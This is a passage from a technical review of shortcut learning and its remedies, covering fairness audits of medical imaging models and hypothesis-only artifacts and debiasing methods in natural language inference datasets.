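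Brown and colleagues trained 125 models to detect pleural effusion in each of three datasets. In the original NIH data, patients with effusion were on average about three years older than those without. The rank correlation between unfairness and the error in estimating age was −0.22, so models with less information about age were slightly fairer. When the researchers selectively removed images to widen the age difference to 11 years, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. In data with matched ages, it was 0.12 and not statistically significant. The test therefore responded as expected to deliberate changes in the age difference.

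A model can encode an attribute such as age without using it unfairly, so finding age in the features would not have been enough to show unfairness. Among models that encoded age about equally well, error rates varied by 1.6% per decade of patient age for those trained on the matched data, compared with 47% for those trained on the biased data.

Negative results can be hard to interpret, as one skin model illustrates. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, and the model encoded age strongly and performed unequally across ages. But the correlation of −0.18 wasn't statistically significant, and Brown and colleagues looked for other causes. It is almost as large as the −0.22 they took as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data, so the contrast between the two cases is weak.

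The test requires demographic labels and a specific attribute to vary, such as age. It is much better for checking whether the model uses that attribute as a shortcut than for finding out which shortcut the model uses.

### What held up at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report the largest comparison in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods. The methods included ordinary training, group DRO, resampling, and DANN, which uses gradient reversal. They then tested the models on five other X-ray collections, including ones from Spain and Vietnam.

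The main measure was the difference between demographic groups in how often a model misses disease. For enlarged hearts, ordinary training produced a gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. On new images from Boston, both group DRO and DANN could close the gap while keeping a similar AUC. For some tasks, though, reducing the gap also lowered precision and made the models' probabilities less reliable.

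Accuracy in Boston predicted overall accuracy at the other hospitals, but fairness in Boston often didn't predict fairness elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the other hospitals, and in 3 others the relationship was only weakly positive. A fairness gap can also appear when a model is moved to a new hospital. One model trained at Stanford wrongly labeled sick men and women as healthy at about the same rate there, but in Boston the rate was 3.2 points higher for women.

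DANN had the smallest average gap at new hospitals across 42 settings. A related approach to choosing a finished model also worked well. Picking the one whose features revealed least about the patient's demographic group did better than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The reported P values, as low as $10^{-117}$, seem to come from comparing 1,000 resampled averages, so they don't measure the size of the advantage.

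The success of this rule is compatible with Brown and colleagues' finding that information about age was a poor guide to fairness, because they were comparing models trained on different datasets. Among models trained on the same data, both studies found that those encoding more demographic information tended to be less fair. DANN's result is also compatible with the CheXpert experiment, where it performed poorly compared with rebalancing after Müller and Berens introduced a 95% correlation. Yang and colleagues used the natural correlations in the Boston data, where hiding the attribute removes less information about the disease.

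These results support removing named attributes before a model moves to a new hospital. They don't show which method would handle chest drains or scanner differences, because every method that targeted a shortcut was given demographic labels.

### Can explanations reveal a planted tag?

*Attri-Net (2024)* presents a classifier that produces a typical image of each diagnosis along with its answer. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts and trained the model on them. The text was legible in the typical image for that diagnosis and faintly visible in the one for fluid in the lungs, probably because the two conditions often occur together. After the researchers trained the model to avoid the text, it disappeared from the explanation.

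Unlike the heatmaps that Adebayo and colleagues tested, an image that summarizes a whole class can show a tag even when the patient's own X-ray has none. But viewers might miss a slight difference in sharpness, which is harder to recognize than a block of text. The text's disappearance is also only indirect evidence that the model stopped using it, since Viviano and colleagues found that better heatmaps need not mean better predictions.

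*Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining (2023)* tested explanations on confounders that nobody had planted. A program called DiffChest generated altered versions of X-rays, and a radiologist looked in them for features, such as catheters, that had appeared along with the disease. Three radiologists then checked the original images and found the same confounders in a large share of them. This confirms that the correlations exist in the data, but it doesn't show how much a separate diagnostic model would rely on them.

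### Audits of newer models

The need for labels is a central concern in recent work. *Beyond Metadata (2026)* argues that group robustness methods assume information that hospitals often lack, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis (2026)* notes that dividing patients by recorded attributes misses failures caused by unrecorded differences in the image signal. Larger models still need audits. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a leading chest X-ray model had larger gaps between demographic groups than radiologists did.

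Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, search for shortcuts without specifying in advance which ones to look for. A separate program scores how well each image matches each of about 20,000 common English words and a list of medical terms. For each word or term, the method finds the direction in the audited model's internal activity that best predicts the score. It then measures how much shifting the activity slightly in that direction changes the probability of an answer such as "malignant".

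On artificial images with a known shortcut, the ranking correctly identified the direction of the shortcut's effect in 92% of tests. A method that only correlated concepts with the model's answers was correct in 18%, because the correlation in the test images differed from that in the training images. The ranking failed on concepts of position, such as left and right, so it could well miss a shortcut like the patient positioning in the COVID-19 data.

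When applied to skin photographs, the method ranked "tattoo" and "purpura" among the concepts that made the answer "malignant" more likely. The images associated with these words showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. Janizek and colleagues then added purple dots to generated pictures of skin. The dots raised the predicted probability of cancer for darker skin whether or not the prompt included example cases, but for lighter skin only when it included none. The same model's reliance on a shortcut can therefore depend on the prompt. On chest X-rays, the method ranked "wiring" highly, a concept that corresponded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

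This is the closest any of these audits comes to finding an unnamed shortcut in a finished model. A person still had to work out that "tattoo" meant surgical ink, a cue that earlier research had documented in skin models. The audited models were small and open, with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Outside auditors can't apply the method to closed commercial models because it needs access to the models' internal activity.

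One model can also use different cues for different patients. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, map these cues by comparing heatmaps from three networks: the audited one, one trained to predict a suspected attribute, and one trained for the original task on balanced data. They classify regions shared by the audited and attribute networks as shortcuts, after allowing for the balanced network. They then cluster images with similar maps.

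In Achara and colleagues' CheXpert training data, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pleural effusion. The shortcut regions clustered around the breast shadow and lower areas outside the lungs, while the task regions lay over the lungs. These regions also helped locate errors. Across five datasets, the fifth of images with the highest risk scores contained well over a fifth of the mistakes. Covering the shortcut regions narrowed the gap between groups on CheXpert but widened it on some other datasets. The method requires knowing the attribute in advance and having enough balanced data to train the reference network, so its maps can show where a suspected shortcut is, but not which attribute to suspect.

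### The missing trial of an evidence supplier

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which an adversarial evidence supplier selects parts of medical images. The hospital cohorts of Zech and colleagues would be a good place to start. In the cohort where pneumonia was most strongly correlated with Mount Sinai, 990 of that hospital's 10,000 patients had pneumonia, compared with 10 of the NIH's 10,000. Arthur might answer "pneumonia" whenever he recognizes Mount Sinai and "healthy" whenever he recognizes the NIH.

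| Arthur's rule | Patients on whom Morgana can exploit it | Share of that class |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai means pneumonia | 9,010 healthy patients | 47% |
| NIH means healthy | 10 patients with pneumonia | 1% |

Morgana should easily expose the rule about Mount Sinai but have little effect on the one about the NIH. A trial could test this prediction at several strengths of correlation, including perfect correlation.

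Such a trial would also have to handle cues spread over the whole image. If the hospital can be identified from most regions of an X-ray, Merlin could send a patch of lung that a radiologist would accept as evidence, while Arthur classified it by traces of the scanner. The experimenters would need to alter those traces without changing the anatomy and see whether Arthur's answer changed. The concept-based version of the game by Turan and colleagues, which replaces pixels with named findings, might help if the list of findings included medical devices and left out traces of the scanner.

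Chest drains require a different measurement, because an Arthur who recognized only drains could answer "don't know" for every collapsed lung without one and still count as sound. With drains in 80% of cases, his completeness for collapsed lungs would be 80%. The trial should therefore report completeness separately for patients with and without drains. Morgana could attack the shortcut only if the data included patients who still had a drain after the lung had re-expanded, so the researchers would have to count those images first.

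To show what Morgana contributes, the researchers would need to train the same Arthur with Merlin alone and compare both versions with rebalancing, group DRO, gradient reversal and masks on the same images. They should also attack the finished Arthur with a stronger search than the Morgana used in training. Radiologists who don't know which cue the experimenters planted would then try to identify it from Morgana's successful selections. The final test would use untreated patients and a hospital that contributed no training data.

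## What natural language inference shows

In natural language inference, a model classifies the relationship between a *premise* and a *hypothesis*. Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field". The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from it (entailment), "The pets are sitting on a couch" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true (neutral). The task has an advantage over X-rays for studying shortcuts because, by definition, the hypothesis alone should not determine the answer. Researchers can therefore use an opponent to target a whole class of shortcuts without knowing which words cause them.

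### Answering without the premise

The three hypotheses above come from the instructions for SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its makers showed paid workers photo captions and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) shows that the workers developed habits for each kind. They often wrote contradictions by adding "no" or "nobody", or by saying that someone was asleep. For neutral hypotheses they added a purpose or a cause, and for entailments they replaced a specific word with a general one, as the instructions did with "animals" and "outdoors". Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral.

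A simple text classifier that never saw the premise labeled 67.0% of SNLI examples correctly. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. On six of them, the network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only (%) | Always the commonest answer (%) |
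|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers wrote them | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | workers wrote them, for many kinds of text | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | a program filled in templates | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | school science questions | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | a program generated them | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | a program swapped in paraphrases | 61.1 | 57.5 |

These figures describe the data. To see how much models that read both sentences relied on the same clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test pairs into those that a classifier shown only the hypothesis got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the first set and 72.7% on the second. A model that used only the clues in the hypothesis would have scored close to zero on the second set, so this one clearly used the premise too. The gap between its scores may overstate how much it relied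 on the clues, because pairs without an obvious clue could be harder for other reasons.

Morgana, the adversarial evidence supplier, could use only the pairs in which such a word is misleading. *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) reports that 108 SNLI hypotheses contained "sleeping" and 88% of them were contradictions, which leaves her about 13 pairs. "Nobody" occurred in 52 hypotheses, all of them contradictions, so she would have no pair to use against it.

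### Sentences that share their words

Another shortcut uses both sentences. If every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the answer is usually entailment. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that 2,158 pairs in the MultiNLI training data support this rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is correct for 89% of the pairs it covers. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise only, so a model could keep this shortcut and handle those exceptions with a second one.

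McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS from 30,000 pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. Half of the pairs are entailments. They trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model that was then among the best. On the pairs that aren't entailments, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% right when the subject and object were swapped. Paid workers averaged only 76% on HANS, but they did about equally well on both kinds of pair, which suggests that they weren't treating shared words as a sign of entailment.

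Adding 30,000 similar pairs, about 8% of the size of the original training data, largely fixed the problem. Part of the improvement came from learning the templates. When McCoy and colleagues left passive-voice entailments out of the added pairs but kept passive-voice non-entailments, BERT got every passive-voice entailment wrong.

Hiding words can change the meaning of a premise, a problem that doesn't arise with cows and grass. In "The actor was paid by the judge", Morgana could hide "was" and "by", which leaves "The actor paid the judge". The remaining words do entail the hypothesis, so the classifier, Arthur, would be right to answer "entailment". Training it to abstain would teach it to discount good evidence. Deiseroth and colleagues hid whole sentences of a document, which mostly avoids this problem, but a premise is often only one sentence long.

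### Adversaries that read only the hypothesis

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, turned the premise-blind classifier into an opponent. Ordinary training maximizes the probability of the label $y$ given the premise $P$ and the hypothesis $H$. They wanted to maximize the probability of the premise given the other two, because nobody can recover a premise from clues in the hypothesis. By Bayes' rule,

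$$\log p(P \mid y,H) = \log p(y \mid P,H) - \log p(y \mid H) + \log p(P \mid H) .$$

They treat the last term as constant. The first term rewards the model for the right answer, and the second subtracts the reward it could earn from the hypothesis alone. An adversary estimates the second term by predicting the label from the model's internal representation of the hypothesis, and gradient reversal trains the model to make that prediction fail.

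The first test used a toy problem in which the premise and the hypothesis were each the letter *a* or *b*, and the answer was "true" if they matched. In training, every hypothesis in a true pair also had a *c* attached. An ordinary model learned to rely on the *c* and scored 50% when tested without it. A model trained with a strong enough adversary scored 100%.

The *c* predicted the label perfectly in training, and Morgana can't help in that situation. This adversary succeeded because a person had chosen where it should look. The training is designed to remove any information in the hypothesis that predicts the label on its own. That includes the *c* but not the hypothesis's own letter, which reveals nothing about the label unless the model also sees the premise. The same training would not remove word overlap, which depends on both sentences. It also doesn't expose spurious features, since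 it removes the *c* without anyone learning that it was there.

On real data the gains were smaller. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, repeated the experiment with up to 20 adversaries at once. Both teams trained on SNLI and tested on other datasets. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained without an adversary. SNLI-hard consists of the pairs that Gururangan and colleagues' premise-blind classifier got wrong.

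| Test data | One adversary, Belinkov and colleagues | One adversary, Stacey and colleagues | 20 adversaries, Stacey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | −1.8 | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| MultiNLI, familiar kinds of text | +1.4 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| MultiNLI, new kinds of text | +1.7 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | +2.0 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| SICK | +1.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| MPE | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
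| JOCI | +0.2 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| SciTail | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| ADD-ONE | 0.0 | −2.3 | +1.3 |
| DPR | +1.1 | +2.9 | +0.9 |
| FN+ | +1.6 | +6.8 | +12.2 |
| SPR | +6.5 | +10.3 | +13.5 |

Stacey and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5 points with 20 adversaries, including SNLI itself. Without FN+ and SPR, the average gain is about 0.6. Even with 20 adversaries, the model scored only about 51% on FN+ and 44% on SPR, where always giving the most common answer would score 57% and 65%, so its gains on those two are hard to read as better inference. The result on SNLI-hard is more convincing, because the sentences resemble the training data and only the clues are missing. The gain there was statistically significant with 20 adversaries but not with one.

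Clues to the label can remain even when the adversary fails to find it. In their companion study, Belinkov and colleagues froze the part of the model that represents the hypothesis and trained a new classifier on its output. The new classifier did nearly as well as an ordinary premise-blind model. Stacey and colleagues tested their largest representations for remaining clues. A new classifier recovered the label from the hypothesis 66% of the time without adversarial training, 62% after training against one adversary and 53% after training against 20.

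Those figures are for linear classifiers. After a model was trained against ten linear adversaries, a linear classifier recovered 56%, but a more flexible one recovered 66%, as much as a linear classifier recovered when the model was trained with no adversary. So the training had hidden the clues only from linear classifiers. An auditor using a weak Morgana could likewise miss clues that a stronger one would find.

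### Making the easy pairs count for less

Instead of hiding the clues, training can give the model less reason to use them. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a deliberately limited model that sees only the suspect feature, such as how many words the two sentences share. They then train the main model together with it, multiplying the probabilities that the two give to each class:

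$$\hat p \propto p_{\text{main}} \cdot p_{\text{biased}} .$$

After training, they discard the limited model.

Suppose 100 pairs have full word overlap, 90 of them are entailments, and there are only two possible answers. The limited model gives entailment a probability of 90%. If the main model is undecided, the combined probability is also 90%. Each of the 90 entailments then pushes the main model towards "entailment" with a strength of 0.1, and each of the 10 exceptions pushes it away with a strength of 0.9. Both sides total 9 and cancel, so the main model gains nothing by relying on overlap. If there were no exceptions, the limited model would soon be certain and right every time, and the main model would learn nothing useful or harmful from these pairs.

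A simpler version multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability that the limited model assigns to the right answer. For BERT, this reweighting raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 69.2%, compared with 67.9% for the combined model. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell from 84.2% to 83.5% with reweighting and 83.0% with the combined model. Reweighting did much worse in a test where an added token usually ruled out one of three answers without identifying the right one. The limited model then assigned the right answer a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights hardly differed. Clark and colleagues also found that accuracy on HANS varied widely between training runs.

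Product-of-experts training is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that the technique lowered a model's agreement on SNLI with a model that doesn't see the premise from 49.85% to 45.00%, a modest change.

It also unexpectedly makes the spurious feature easier to detect in the model's internal representations. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained simple classifiers to detect the feature from those representations. They measured *compression*, which is the number of bits needed to transmit whether the feature is present without the representation, divided by the number needed with it. A value of 1 means that the representation doesn't help. In the table, the feature is that the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise, and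 accuracy is for HANS pairs where this is misleading. Focal loss is another way of giving less weight to pairs that a limited model solves.

| Version of BERT | Compression | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on MultiNLI | 1.9 | not applicable |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Combined with a limited model | 4.3 | 27.2 |
| Focal loss | 4.7 | 57.6 |

Models that relied less on a spurious feature in their answers tended to encode it more clearly. This correlation appeared in six of the seven combinations of dataset and feature, though each combination included only six to eight models. The exception was negation in MultiNLI, where some methods made the feature easier to detect without improving the answers.

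This need not be a failure, because a model may have to detect overlap to determine when word order needs closer checking. But inspecting a model's representations and testing its answers can lead to opposite conclusions about the same training method. Finding a feature in the representations is poor evidence that the model relies on it, as Brown and colleagues found with age in X-rays.

### Groups and explanations in MultiNLI

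Group DRO, a training method that gives the most weight to the group on which the model does worst, needs someone to name the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues divided MultiNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest group, entailment examples with one of these words, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
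|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 66.4 |
| All groups sampled equally often | 81.2 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO | 81.4 | 77.7 |

On the bird and face images, equal sampling achieved most of group DRO's improvement. On natural language inference, it did worse than ordinary training, apparently because the model fitted the rarest group closely at the expense of the others. An opponent that responds to the current losses avoids this. Group DRO's gain depended on stopping training early. When BERT trained until it fitted nearly every example, group DRO reached only 66.4%, and the stronger weight penalties that had worked on images didn't help.

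People can also supply reasons instead of group labels. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) trained a model to attend more to the words that appeared in people's written explanations of the right answers. Accuracy improved on SNLI and on other datasets, and the model attended more to the premise and less to punctuation. The method is close to explanation-based regularization, but people mark the relevant features instead of the irrelevant ones, so they don't need to suspect a particular shortcut.

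### People as the opponent

Unlike Morgana, a person can write a new example and give the right answer. This can break a correlation that has no exceptions in the data. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes three rounds in which people tried to write examples that a model would get wrong. After each round, the researchers trained a new model and people attacked that one. Training on these examples improved accuracy on several existing benchmarks.

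The improvement alone doesn't show that trying to fool a model helped, since careful new examples might be useful however people write them. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning workers to write questions either to fool a model or without one. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied collection of questions from other sources.

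This experiment used question answering rather than inference, but its random assignment makes it the better test of what the opponent contributes. The result probably occurred because people who want to fool a model concentrate on whatever fools it. Their questions then over-represent that model's weaknesses, which makes them useful for finding shortcuts but less useful as a sample of the task.

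### Deleting easy examples and testing single words

A program can also choose the hard examples. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) presents AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset. It deletes the examples that the classifiers most reliably get right without having trained on them, then repeats this on the rest. After filtering, a strong model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62%, while people still did well.

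Gururangan and colleagues had already warned about this kind of remedy. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mainly in neutral and entailed pairs, so it becomes a clue for those labels. Deletion can also remove examples that are easy for good reasons, such as "dog" entailing "animal", which a model needs to learn. They suggest balancing the clues across the labels.

To balance clues, someone first has to find them. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from the assumption that no single word should carry information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. With three equally common labels, each word should then go with each label a third of the time. If a word occurs in $n$ examples and a share $\hat p$ of them have a given label, the test statistic is

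$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}, \qquad p_0 = \tfrac13 .$$

The word "sleeping" goes with one label in 88% of its 108 examples, which gives a $z$ of about 12, far beyond what chance would produce. But $z$ grows with the size of the dataset. A word that goes with one label 40% of the time has a $z$ of 1.4 after 100 examples and 14 after 10,000. In a large enough collection, nearly every word will fail the test, including many that hardly affect a model. The test also can't detect word overlap, because overlap isn't a property of any one word.

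### Hypotheses written by language models

Researchers now often ask language models to write training data, and this data also contains clues to the label. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) tested classifiers that see only the hypothesis on hypotheses from three language models. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses got 72% right on SNLI's own test data and 88% on data written by GPT-4. So GPT-4's clues were largely the same as those of the paid workers, only more consistent. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did better on another's than on SNLI. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) suggests this may mean that the models share similar biases. If so, mixing data from several of them would do little to remove the clues.

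*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports the opposite result. Two 27-billion-parameter models had F1 scores of 21% to 29% without the premise. Random guessing would give 33.3%, so the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. That comparison is doubtful because a model that sensibly answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing would have an F1 of only about 17%, averaged over three equally common classes, whatever clues the hypotheses contained. Testing a model without premises is informative only if it has first been trained on the dataset's hypotheses and could have learned their clues.

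### Finding a shortcut and checking that the model uses it

The methods so far either need someone to name the spurious feature or reduce a model's reliance on such features without naming them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tries to name the features and remove the reliance automatically. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, such as one that checks whether the hypothesis contains a negation. *UNMASK* then uses statistical tests to keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

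The next steps test whether a particular classifier uses each pattern. The first step is to check whether the classifier still favours the label associated with the pattern on examples that have the pattern but a different label. If it does, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and a second language model checks the rewrites. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then drops, Ravuru and Srivastava count the pattern as a shortcut. Human auditors checked 100 of the accepted rewrites and found that 94 had kept the right answer.

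On MultiNLI, the search produced ten patterns, including three forms of word overlap, negation and the length of the hypothesis. BERT used nine, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, used six. One pattern paired "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It multiplied the odds of its label by ten, yet neither model relied on it. In film reviews, words like "wonderful" are legitimate evidence, but a single-word test would have flagged them. The check found no shortcuts among the 13 film review patterns it could test.

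The same small programs can sort the training data into groups, so the methods from earlier sections no longer need people to label the groups. On HANS, the best of these methods raised BERT's accuracy by 12.58 points to 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 across three runs. On online comments, where mentions of some identities correlate with the label "toxic", retraining the last layer on the automatic groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached using human-labelled groups. Six of the ten patterns for the comments referred to identities in the official list, although the search had no access to that list.

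Debiased versions of BERT did much worse on Adversarial NLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool models. They scored between 23% and 30% on its three rounds, below the 33% expected from random guessing. Correcting for the nine patterns that BERT used evidently leaves many other weaknesses that people can exploit. The two classifiers are also small by current standards, so the results don't show which of these shortcuts the latest models use.

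The search for patterns needs only data, so it can run before anyone trains a classifier, when Morgana would have nothing to attack. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. In the collection's safety section, an apologetic refusal predicted the label with a precision of 1.00. Whether the pattern is spurious depends on whether the refusals were the right response, which can't be determined from the count. Almost no examples with the pattern have the other label, so the first check on a trained model would have few examples to use. The rewriting step could still test the pattern, because a language model can write the missing examples.
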